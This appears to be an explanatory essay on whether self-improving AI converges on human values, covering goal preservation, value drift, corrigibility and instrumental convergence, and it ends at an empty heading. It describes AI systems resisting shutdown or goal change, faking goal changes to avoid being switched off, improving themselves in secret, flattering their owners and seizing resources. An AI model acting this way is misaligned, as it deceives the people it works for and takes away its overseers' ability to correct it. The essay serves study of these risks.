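# Are human values a natural attractor for self-improving AI?

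## What the question asks

A self-improving AI system improves its performance by changing its own code, instructions or weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), or by building a successor. When each improved version makes a better one, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

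Good was writing about the ability of such machines, which is a separate matter from what they would pursue. Each round of redesign could change a system's goals, whether by accident or by the system's own choice. Some people expect these changes to move the goals towards the things humans care about, even if the system's makers never put those things in. They expect human values to be an attractor, a term from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time.

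### Goals, fixed points and attractors

A final goal, also called a terminal goal or terminal value, is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. If someone takes the bus to see a friend, the bus ride is an instrumental goal, and they would have no reason to take it if the friend moved in next door. Final goals need not look sensible to a human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that wants to calculate decimal places of pi for ever.

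Most systems would have several goals that sometimes conflict. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote some of the early papers on self-improving systems, gives an example in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), where a program that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters. Economists handle such conflicts with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the system prefers. Suppose the program assigns 3 to a won game of chess, 2 to a won game of checkers and 0 to any loss. If it is equally likely to win either game, it plays chess. But if it expects to win half its chess games and 90% of its checkers games, it plays checkers, because checkers is worth 1.8 on average and chess 1.5.

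The other terms describe a process that moves from state to state. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls about, loses speed to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is nudged, it rolls back. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, which is a state that a process moves towards from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The inside of the bowl is the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends up at the bottom.

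On a flat table, the ball stays wherever anyone puts it. Every position is a fixed point, a state that the process leaves unchanged, but none is an attractor, because a ball nudged an inch away stays there instead of returning.

Arithmetic also shows the difference. If x is the current state and f(x) is the state one step later, a fixed point is any x with f(x) = x.

| Rule | Fixed points | What happens nearby | Picture |
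| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f(x) = x/2 | 0 | 8 goes to 4, 2, 1 and on towards 0 | ball in a bowl |
| f(x) = x | every number | 8 stays at 8 | ball on a flat table |
| f(x) = 2x | 0 | 0.01 goes to 0.02, 0.04 and on away from 0 | ball balanced on an upturned bowl |

Let x be a system's final goal and f one round of self-improvement. If human values are a fixed point, a system that already has them keeps them. If they are an attractor, systems with somewhat different goals also come to have them, and a system that strays a little comes back. The word "natural" adds the claim that the basin, the set of starting goals that lead to human values, is large enough to include goals that nobody picked with human values in mind. An attractor with a tiny basin would be of limited use, since designers would have to bring a system's goals very close to human values themselves.

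### Five claims under one name

The update rule f does not have to be self-improvement. People who say that AI systems will end up with human values have at least five processes in mind, and evidence about one may have very little bearing on another.

The most literal version of the question is whether a system that rewrites itself many times would see its final goal move towards human values as a result of the rewriting alone. The answer depends on what a system would do if it could edit its own goal, given that it would use its present goal to decide.

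Human values might also be an attractor because they are useful. Honesty, cooperation and care for others may help with almost any final goal, in which case almost any capable system would adopt them. This argument draws on instrumental convergence, the more general claim that systems with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. We would still need to know which goals are shared, and whether a system that adopted something as a means would keep it once it stopped being useful.

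Competition could change the mix of goals in a population of AI systems even if no single system changed its own. Systems that keep promises and cooperate with others might last longer or spread further than those that don't. Bostrom allows that an intelligent social species elsewhere in the universe might share some human motives, such as group loyalty and resentment of free-riders, because evolution would have shaped it too. It is an open question whether competition and trade among AI systems would have similar effects, and whether the successful systems would care about their partners or only treat them fairly while it benefited them.

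A fourth claim is that, if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent system might discover them much as it discovers theorems, and then act on them. Bostrom's opposing claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The issue is whether greater intelligence leads to better values. Even if it does, those values might not be human values, because a system could discover a true morality that humans dislike.

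Finally, today's language models learn from text that people wrote. Training starts from a network with random weights, and any pull towards human ways of thinking comes from the data. Bostrom discusses a related idea, which he calls predictability through inheritance, in which a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. For language models, the questions are how much of human values training passes on, and how much of that survives when the system starts to improve itself. It is also debatable whether these count as values that nobody built in, since developers choose the data even if they don't write the values down.

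These processes could also work together. Training on human data might bring a system close enough to human values that its own later reasoning would converge on them, even if neither process would be enough alone. People who make this argument need to defend both steps, but sometimes they defend only one.

### Human values and rich worlds

"Human values" means the things people want for their own sake and would still want if they knew the facts and thought it over. *Complexity of value*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the phrase with a well-known list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. People often pursue several of these at once, but none seems to reduce to another.

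Humans disagree about values, which makes it unclear what a system could converge on. Part of the disagreement is about means. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, invents a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and differ only about which side is safer, so a traffic-control AI that knew the accident figures could satisfy both. He concedes that he can't think of an interesting real dispute that is this simple, and some disagreement about final goals presumably remains. This is less of a problem because an attractor can be a region as well as a single point, and Bostrom argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. On that scale, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together. The question is therefore whether self-improving systems end up somewhere in or near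 that cluster.

Some people accept that an AI system may never share human values but still expect its goals to leave the world full of different kinds of minds, living things, cultures and activities that humans would be glad to have exist. They usually point to curiosity, since a system that likes novelty would seem to have a use for variety.

Richness in this sense is more than complexity. A hard disk filled with the results of coin tosses is about as complex as a disk can be by one standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given thing), because almost certainly no program much shorter than the data could reproduce it. Yet nobody would care if the data were lost. A less artificial example is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might cover a planet with mines, power stations, laboratories and launch sites complex enough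 that an engineer could spend a lifetime studying them. But the system would value none of this for its own sake, and if there were no humans left, nobody else would either.

A commenter in *Complexity based moral values*, another LessWrong discussion, compares complexity in morals with consistency in beliefs. True beliefs are consistent, but someone trying to make all their beliefs consistent may change a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, humans value many things that happen to be complex, but making the world more complex doesn't necessarily make it better. The opposite failure is also possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes a future without human values as perhaps "just a dull, boring loss", with no evil intent involved.

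### How the question took shape

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nearly book-length text is about how to design "Friendly AI", by which he meant systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He expected such systems to improve far past the human level, perhaps quickly, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. As an ideal, he described a truly perfect system that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy of Friendliness, the system would redesign itself to follow it. This amounts to a basin of attraction around good values, but one that designers would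 have to construct.

The next argument for convergence did not depend on good design. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement pushes systems towards one architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics, and gives them four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In his account, systems with all sorts of goals are drawn to the same way of making decisions and the same means. He thought the best of the resulting traits could bring peace and prosperity and the worst are those of human psychopaths. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) made the same point with a chess-playing robot that turns dangerous although nobody programmed it to do harm.

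Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, replied to two common reactions, that a simple design will suffice and that constraining an AI is unnecessary or undesirable. He maintained that the problem has a solution but not a simple one, and that a wise strategy would start from detailed learning of human values. The title of the paper's longer version states his thesis, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

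A year later Bostrom presented orthogonality and instrumental convergence as two theses. He called Omohundro's papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the system feels and might resist. He notes that filling out a tax return serves many purposes, but nobody has a drive to do it. If both theses hold, an observer who knows that a system is highly intelligent can infer a fair amount about how it will pursue its goals but very little about what those goals are.

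### Self-improvement by late 2026

All of that theory was written before any AI system could do much AI research, but by late 2026 practice had partly caught up. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic found no area of this work in which Claude ran fully on its own. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Some outside evidence comes from the nonprofit METR, which concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid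 Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at OpenAI, a rival company, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI was speeding up AI development at both companies, but humans remained central, and this is still some way short of a system that builds its successor alone.

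It is much less clear where self-improvement leads. Conitzer argued in November 2026 that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. He based this partly on a working group he had joined that October at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's task was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense, and the proposals ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had quite different futures in mind, which he sorts into three levels. The AI might be a supercharged version of today's systems, still mostly confined to the digital world. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, while reasoning in terms that people can follow. Or it might think in concepts that people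 cannot grasp, so asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

One working group is weak evidence about the state of a field, and Bostrom was more hopeful about prediction. He thought people could use instrumental reasons to predict some of a superintelligence's behavior even without understanding its inner workings. The two positions are partly compatible, because people could predict that a system will gather resources without knowing what it will do with them. That uncertainty would matter most at Conitzer's third level, where people could no longer correct the system's goals by giving it feedback on the results. Whether those goals ended up near human values would then depend on where the system started and the direction in which the process itself changed them.

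## Why a self-improving system tends to keep its goals

A system that can edit its own goal must use its current goal to decide whether to do so. Omohundro bases his case for goal preservation on this. If he is right, a self-improving system will usually keep its goal, whether or not humans would approve of that goal.

### The argument with numbers

The argument has three premises. The system can predict, at least roughly, what would happen if it changed its goal. It compares the predicted futures using its current goal. And a future version with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the current one. If all three hold, the system will usually reject the change.

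Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, gets the goal of burning them. The agent would now be working against what it used to care about, so if it had foreseen the change, it would have tried to prevent it.

Suppose an AI that only wants paperclips, usually called a paperclip maximizer, considers caring about thumbtacks instead. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and thousands of thumbtacks but only 2 paperclips if it switches. Since it hasn't switched yet, it counts only paperclips, so keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 2. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use the same two products in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* to explain that a system considering a switch still judges it by its old goal.

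The system might still take risks with its goal. Suppose an upgrade would triple its output from 100 paperclips to 300 but has a 10% chance of corrupting the goal, in which case it would make only 2. The expected output with the upgrade is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 2, or about 270, so the system should install it if there is no safer way to get the same increase. After ten upgrades like this, the original goal has about a 35% chance of being intact.

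Omohundro expects self-improving systems to look hard for safer ways to modify themselves, because a subtle change of goal could make a system act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He thinks such a system would study its own workings before changing them, and would make explicit any goals that its programmers had left implicit in an algorithm.

### Which designs the argument covers

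*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that it holds for some agent designs and fails for others. At each time step in the model, the agent acts on the world and picks the utility function it will use at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies that value by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a point is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The best possible future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

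They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will be acting in the future | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | the one it has now | its modified self | keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either | gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | its present self | may change its goal by accident |

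Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will then get the maximum score without winning a game. The realistic agent can find the bug and not use it, because it judges the future by its current utility function, which values wins, and a future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the command would affect how it plays later, so it has no reason to either type it or avoid it.

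For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version acts optimally by the original goal. If the present version chooses the best action by that goal, it won't pick a successor that does worse by it, because leaving itself unchanged would score higher. So the next version also chooses the best action, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it. Everitt and colleagues admit that the agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they defined the agent as one that scores the future by its original goal. But the theorem shows designers what they would have to build. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result. That result agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's analysis of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function.

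The theorem has a loophole, because a realistic chess agent might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. That would change what the agent sees but not its utility function. Omohundro describes a similar failure in a robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize the register, adding to it directly is quicker than playing chess. Miller and colleagues argue that a system like this has kept its goal, and that its designers were wrong about what the goal was.

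The model also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. This assumption is hard to meet when a system builds a successor smarter than itself, because the system can't fully simulate what the successor will think of. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points to theoretical work on how an agent could justify trusting such a successor, and describes the existing proofs of goal preservation as conditional results about idealized agents.

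### Every goal gets the same protection

The same calculation applies to goals other than making paperclips. An AI that shares human values and considers dropping them will predict that this would leave less friendship and beauty in the world, and will refuse. An AI that has most human values but cares nothing for freedom will refuse to start caring about it, because this would divert resources from things it does value. Human values are therefore a fixed point of self-improvement, but so is nearly every other set of values, and self-improvement doesn't pull a system toward human values in particular.

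*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent that always picks the best action by its own utility function, which differs from the human one by up to ε at each step. Measured by the human utility function, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it is the same after a million rounds of self-modification as after one. That is reassuring, but the agent also has no reason to reduce the loss.

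*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a very intelligent system would have reason to correct a false belief but not a goal that people find silly. If an AI keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments, nearly any goal gives it a reason to fix the problem, because accurate predictions help with nearly anything. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see that having this goal leads to very tall cheesecakes, and approve, even if it knows that its makers wanted something else. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but people who learn this do not usually spend all their time at a sperm or egg donor clinic.

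### How copying errors accumulate

A self-improving system could also change its goals by mistake, not just by choice. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the fit between its predecessor's goal and human values, and nothing repairs the loss. After 100 generations, the fit is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar calculation in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He finds that an alignment technique that starts out 99.9% accurate falls to roughly 95% after 50 generations and around 60% after 500.

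| Fit kept by each generation | After 50 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

The result is sensitive to the error rate, which nobody knows for real systems. The calculation also assumes that errors are always harmful and that each generation copies only from the one before. A system that aimed to preserve its goal could keep a clean copy of the original and check each new version against it, so generation 100 might be about as faithful as generation 1. This would be easy if the goal were a line of code, but it is much harder for a neural network, where whatever counts as the goal is spread over billions of weights.

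Once an error gets into the goal, goal preservation makes it harder to remove. The tenth generation of a system judges proposed changes by its own goal, which contains nine rounds of errors. If it later finds a copy of the original goal, it may have no reason to restore it. The goal stays where the last error left it, and there is no reason to expect a long series of accidental changes to move it towards human values in particular.

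Tětek and colleagues also found a source of drift that needs no copying errors. They consider an agent that has the right utility function but sometimes makes choices up to ε worse than the best one. The agent discounts future losses, so at the first step it counts a loss at step t as only γ^(t−1) of its size. It may therefore accept a modification at the first step that causes a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With the same numbers as before, this possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50, and by step 67 it covers all 10 available points.

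That is the worst case, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. Still, it doesn't follow from Everitt's theorem that a nearly perfect agent keeps its goal nearly perfectly. A small flaw in the agent's decisions can do more damage in the long run than a small flaw in its goal.

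### When a system has reason to change its goal

Omohundro gives three exceptions to his argument. First, a goal may refer to itself. If a system wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible, the obvious way is to overwrite the function. He calls this case very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to design such a system. Second, a utility function may take up so much storage that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, a system might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though revenge would set back its other goals, and then show the new function to its rivals so that the threat makes them leave it alone. Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman and finds it more interesting than the other two.

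Miller and colleagues develop this last exception. They ask how a different goal could lead to something better by the old goal's standard if the old goal already recommends the best possible behavior. Their answer is that other agents may react to the goal itself. For example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner might threaten to shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. Behaving differently won't help, because he is using the scanner to check what you want.

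Blackmail can similarly give a system a reason to change its goals. Suppose someone threatens to destroy 50 of a system's paperclips unless it hands over 10. A system that values only paperclips will hand over the 10, and since everyone knows this, it can expect more threats. If it publicly rewrites its utility function so that giving in to blackmail carries an enormous penalty, a blackmailer has nothing to gain from threatening it, and the system ends up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

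This could also move a system towards human values. In a story that opens their paper, programmers become nervous about a paperclip maximizer and might switch it off, which would stop it from making more paperclips. If it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, they let it run and it makes plenty. It later extends its concern to humanity in general, for the same reason. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it doesn't want to, because it really did change its goal.

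Such a bargain depends on the balance of power when the system makes it. Miller and colleagues say that a system far stronger than everyone around it would have no need to please anyone and would probably keep its goal. The others must also be able to see the goal, at least in part. Faking the change would serve the system's old goal better, and in the story the system is honest only because it thinks it would probably be caught. So humans would have to be able to shut the system down, and to tell a real change from a fake one, when it was deciding. A system that improved itself in secret would not have this reason to change its goal.

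Bargaining can also lead a system to oppose its original goal. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer might form an alliance and each adopt a goal that values both objects equally. If they then meet a stronger AI that aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, both might agree to adopt its goal, because by their current goal the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer would then aim to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change made sense under the goal it had at the time. As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that a system accept a new goal only if it better serves every goal the system has had so far.

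In other cases the system's present goal gives it no clear answer. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, and anyone who charges for the journey can take their money indefinitely. He expects a self-improving system to find such circles in its own preferences and remove them. It can do this by dropping any one of the three preferences, but the favorite city depends on which one it drops:

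| Preference dropped | Order that remains |
| --- | --- |
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago |
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York |

All three orders are consistent, so wanting to be consistent gives a system no reason to choose one over the others. If training left a system with conflicting impulses, some of them humane, making them consistent could strengthen the humane ones or delete them.

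A system might also discover that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Suppose an eighteenth-century machine was built to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from things as they burned. After learning modern chemistry, the machine would know that no possible future contains phlogiston, so all futures would rank equally under its goal. Judging changes by its present goal therefore wouldn't help it choose a new one. It might decide to collect combustion gases, remove oxygen from the air, or do nothing. The outcome would depend on how the machine translates old concepts into new ones, and someone would have to design that process carefully to make it choose as a human would. A goal about "people" might run into the same trouble if a system could copy or merge minds.

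### Whether the system has a fixed goal to keep

Goal preservation assumes that a system has a goal and uses it to decide how to change. Omohundro supports this assumption with a theorem from economics. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing some utility function can waste resources, like a driver whose circular preferences keep him driving between three cities. Competitors will exploit the weaknesses they find, and a system that can inspect itself has reason to remove even those they haven't found.

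The theorem alone does not show that a system will keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that any behavior is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score to exactly that behavior. Even a system that changed its goals every week would maximize a utility function that rewards changing goals every week. To preserve its goals, a system must have a goal about the world that stays the same as it learns, and must use that goal to evaluate changes to itself. Avoiding losses may push a system toward meeting these conditions, but it would meet them only if the losses were large enough to be worth fixing.

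In the standard theory, learning that the store is out of orange juice changes the value of going there but shouldn't change how much you like orange juice. Humans don't fit this theory very well, because their minds don't keep these two kinds of change apart. Yudkowsky and Soares note that someone who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times may become fond of the drive and value it for itself. People also change their principles after reading a novel, or start out not caring about slavery and later decide that it matters.

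Current AI systems may be even further from the theory. They consist largely of neural networks with no separately written utility function, and people still decide most of what changes between versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that a system can revise its own improvement process, including the criteria for accepting a new version, so any guarantee about the old process needs checking again. Experiments have followed such systems over only short series of updates.

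A system without a fixed goal has less reason to resist changes to its values, whether they bring it closer to human values or take it further away. Yudkowsky and Soares think that messy goals make the outcome harder to predict, and that AI systems will be messy in their own ways. If they are right, even a system that started with human values might not keep them, and anyone who expects convergence has to explain what would push AI systems toward those values.

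### Christiano's basin of attraction

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible over time. He calls a system corrigible if it tells people about its mistakes, spares them nasty surprises, leaves them in control, and makes sure that its successors do the same. Most people would want their AI to do these things, so a system that tries to do what a particular person wants in the near term would tend to do them. He concludes that designers can aim for a broad basin of attraction rather than a narrow target.

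Suppose an assistant has a habit of playing down bad news, but its owner would rather hear it. Once the assistant understands this, its goal of doing what she wants gives it a reason to drop the habit and to make sure the next version doesn't have it. This is the same reasoning Omohundro described, since the assistant is judging a change by its present goal. It leads to a different result here because the goal refers to something outside the assistant, what its owner wants, and the assistant can be wrong by that standard.

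If this works, it could stop the drift in the earlier table. Suppose each generation still adds an error of one percentage point but also repairs half the gap it inherits. A system that starts 20 points away from what its owner wants will be 11 points away after one generation, then 6.5, then 4.25, and will eventually settle at 2. A system that starts with no gap also settles at 2. The fit after 100 generations is then about 98%, compared with 37% without correction.

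The basin, however, contains only systems that already want, at least roughly, to help. A paperclip maximizer that learns what its makers prefer has no reason to act on those preferences. Christiano's claim is therefore about how accurately someone has to build a good system, and he doesn't say that any intelligent system would become one. The attractor is also corrigibility, and human values affect the system only because it keeps listening to humans who have them. A system with a cruel owner would presumably get better at helping her be cruel.

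A more serious difficulty is that a system might correct some kinds of error and protect others. An assistant that is mistaken about what its owner wants has reason to learn the truth. But suppose training has instead given it the goal of getting her to *say* that she is satisfied, which looks almost the same from outside. If it then learns that she hates flattery, it will flatter her less obviously. By its own standards it has nothing to correct, and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would resist any attempt to change its goal. Something similar could happen with a flaw that people find more appealing. An assistant might become attached to its owner's brother and resolve to obey her unless she tries to harm him. Many people would think well of it for this, but it would now defend that commitment against correction.

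Everitt and colleagues warn that if an AI learns human values by altering its utility function, a realistic agent will want to switch the learning off, because its future actions would otherwise serve a different goal. To avoid this, the system has to treat "what my owner wants" as a fixed goal and everything it learns as evidence about what that is. It can then recover from many mistakes, but not from a change that stops it from learning.

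Yudkowsky and Soares expect complications to compound further once a system starts to modify itself, so slightly different starting points can lead to very different ends. They say they know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were five, six or seven, and who aren't sure the thought would have come back, or had the same effect, if they had missed it that day. A young AI might have moments like this too. Even if its developers had managed to give it some seeds of kindness, it might decide while redesigning itself that they weren't worth keeping.

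They think the gap in the sum above grows with each generation, while Christiano thinks it shrinks. If it grew by 10% each time, a gap of one point would pass 100 points in the forty-ninth generation. Nobody has measured whether the gap grows or shrinks in a system that redesigns itself over many generations, and the answer could differ between kinds of error.

The childhood stories are weak evidence for the pessimistic view. The people in them grew up with different philosophies but presumably still value friendship and dislike pain, so what they thought at the age of six didn't take them outside the small cluster of human minds that Bostrom describes. The comparison with evolution is also a weaker objection to Christiano's view than to the view that any clever system will come to share human values. Christiano assumes that the assistant wants to please its owner, and it can ask her what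 she wants. Humans never aimed to do what evolution selected for, and they had no way to check whether they had understood it.

But his argument depends heavily on that assumption, and it gives us no way to recognize a system with roughly the right motive. A system that wants to help and one that wants to look helpful would behave much the same while people could still check on them, but only the first would go on to repair itself. The argument also holds only if the owner can still judge what the system plans to do. If the plans became too complicated for her to follow, she would have no informed preference about them for the system to discover, and its corrections would depend on its own guess about what she would have said.

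## Instrumental goals that most systems share

Christiano's argument assumes a system that already aims to help somebody. Instrumental convergence assumes much less, because it concerns the means to a goal rather than the goal itself. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is world peace both need energy, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence would lead to human values only if those values were useful to both systems.

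### What Omohundro and Bostrom put on the list

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) compares a self-improving system to a device that converts resources into expected utility. The basic resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Having more of them helps with nearly any goal, and he derives his four drives from this.

Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. Omohundro expects a system to shift resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same benefit in any part. Suppose an extra gigabyte of memory for endgames would win a chess program five more games, and an extra gigabyte for openings would win it two more. The program should move memory from openings to endgames until the two gains match. Omohundro applies the same rule to what a system remembers, so it should store a meeting with a tiger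 in full detail and use no space on an experience that will never recur.

Self-preservation is one of Omohundro's four drives because a chess program can't win games after someone switches it off. If the same program plans far enough ahead, the acquisition drive will lead it to seek a spaceship to reach the resources in space. Creativity is the search for new ways to increase utility, and Omohundro thinks it pushes systems in a more human direction than the other three drives do.

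Bostrom lists five shared goals: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (his name for goal preservation), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. He does not list creativity separately. He also spends more time on the exceptions, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds a few more.

| Shared goal | Why it helps with most goals | When a system might do without it |
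| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | the system can go on working towards its goal | a stronger AI has the same goal and needs the room |
| Efficiency and better technology | the same inputs produce more | developing the technology costs more than it will ever save |
| Better thinking | the system makes fewer mistakes | it can get reliable advice from someone else |
| Resources | the system can do more of whatever it does | rivals already hold everything within reach |
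| Creativity | the system finds better methods | it already has the best method |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can do without intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Self-improvement might be an exception. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own self-improvement produced. The well-known arguments that humans should worry about building a smarter AI would apply to the AI as well. If he is right, two items on the list can conflict, since a system may have to give up some extra intelligence to protect its goal.

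Bostrom argues that a system without rivals could still have reason to keep acquiring resources, even without the desire for status that drives much human accumulation. He imagines an AI that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if getting more resources doesn't require the AI to give up anything it cares about, it has no reason to stop. He is less sure about a system that thinks other powerful systems might exist, and says that nobody fully understands the strategic considerations in that case.

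### How much of the list is human

Some of these goals sound a lot like human values, but most of the resemblance disappears once we consider whom the goal benefits and when the system would drop it.

| Human value | Nearest shared goal | Where the two part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | self-preservation | the system protects its own operation, and can replace a damaged body |
| Knowledge | better thinking | the system wants only facts that might change a decision |
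| Friendship | trade and alliances | the system drops a partner who stops being useful |
| Play | trying out new methods | the system stops when it expects no further improvement |
| Beauty | efficient design | a sunset saves no energy |
| Fairness | stable rules about property | the rules need to cover only those who could cause trouble |

Of these shared goals, knowledge is probably the closest match to a human value. In the standard theory that Bostrom cites, a piece of information is worth the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it. Suppose a system must choose between two mines. The first will certainly yield 50 units, and the second is equally likely to yield 80 or nothing. Without a survey of the second mine, the system chooses the first, because the second yields only 40 on average. With a survey, it gets 80 half the time and 50 the other half,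 or 65 on average, so the survey is worth 15 units. If the second mine could never yield more than 45, the survey would be worth nothing, because the system would choose the first mine whatever the survey found.

Many people want to know how the dinosaurs lived, although the answer will never affect anything they do. A system that values knowledge only as a means to other goals would have no use for that answer. It might still do a lot of basic science, because it's hard to tell in advance which facts will matter. But it would eventually lose interest in learning more, which might never happen to humans.

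The human value of health has little in common with the self-preservation goal that most systems share. Humans value other people's lives as well as their own, while the shared goal is for each system to keep *itself* running, which gives it no reason to care whether anyone else survives. Sharing the goal of acquiring resources can even cause conflict. When systems all seek matter and energy for themselves, they become more likely to fight over them, like two people who both want the last seat on a bus.

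Omohundro makes the strongest claim about play and beauty, that the creativity drive can give rise to music, love and poetry even though they don't seem economically productive. This may be true of some systems, but his talk offers little argument for it, and a system that wrote poems because they were useful would stop when something else worked better. He also sees an economic pressure to replace physical things with virtual ones, which he admits he doesn't like.

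His case for something like fairness is more developed. He expects systems to want property rights protected because this makes each of them safer. He also describes a defense he calls energy encryption, in which a weak system scrambles its energy supply, perhaps starlight, and keeps the only key. If a stronger system attacks, the weak one destroys the key and the energy becomes useless, so the stronger system does better by trading. But this protects only those who can destroy what they own, which excludes rainforests and most people.

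Bostrom concludes that instrumental values are a poor guarantee of good behavior. A system that calculates digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as this is the best way to get more digits. If it later expected to get more digits in a world without humans, it would immediately act against them. Its final goal would not have changed, so in the bowl and ball analogy, it was never in the basin of human values.

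### When an indifferent system takes a region's resources

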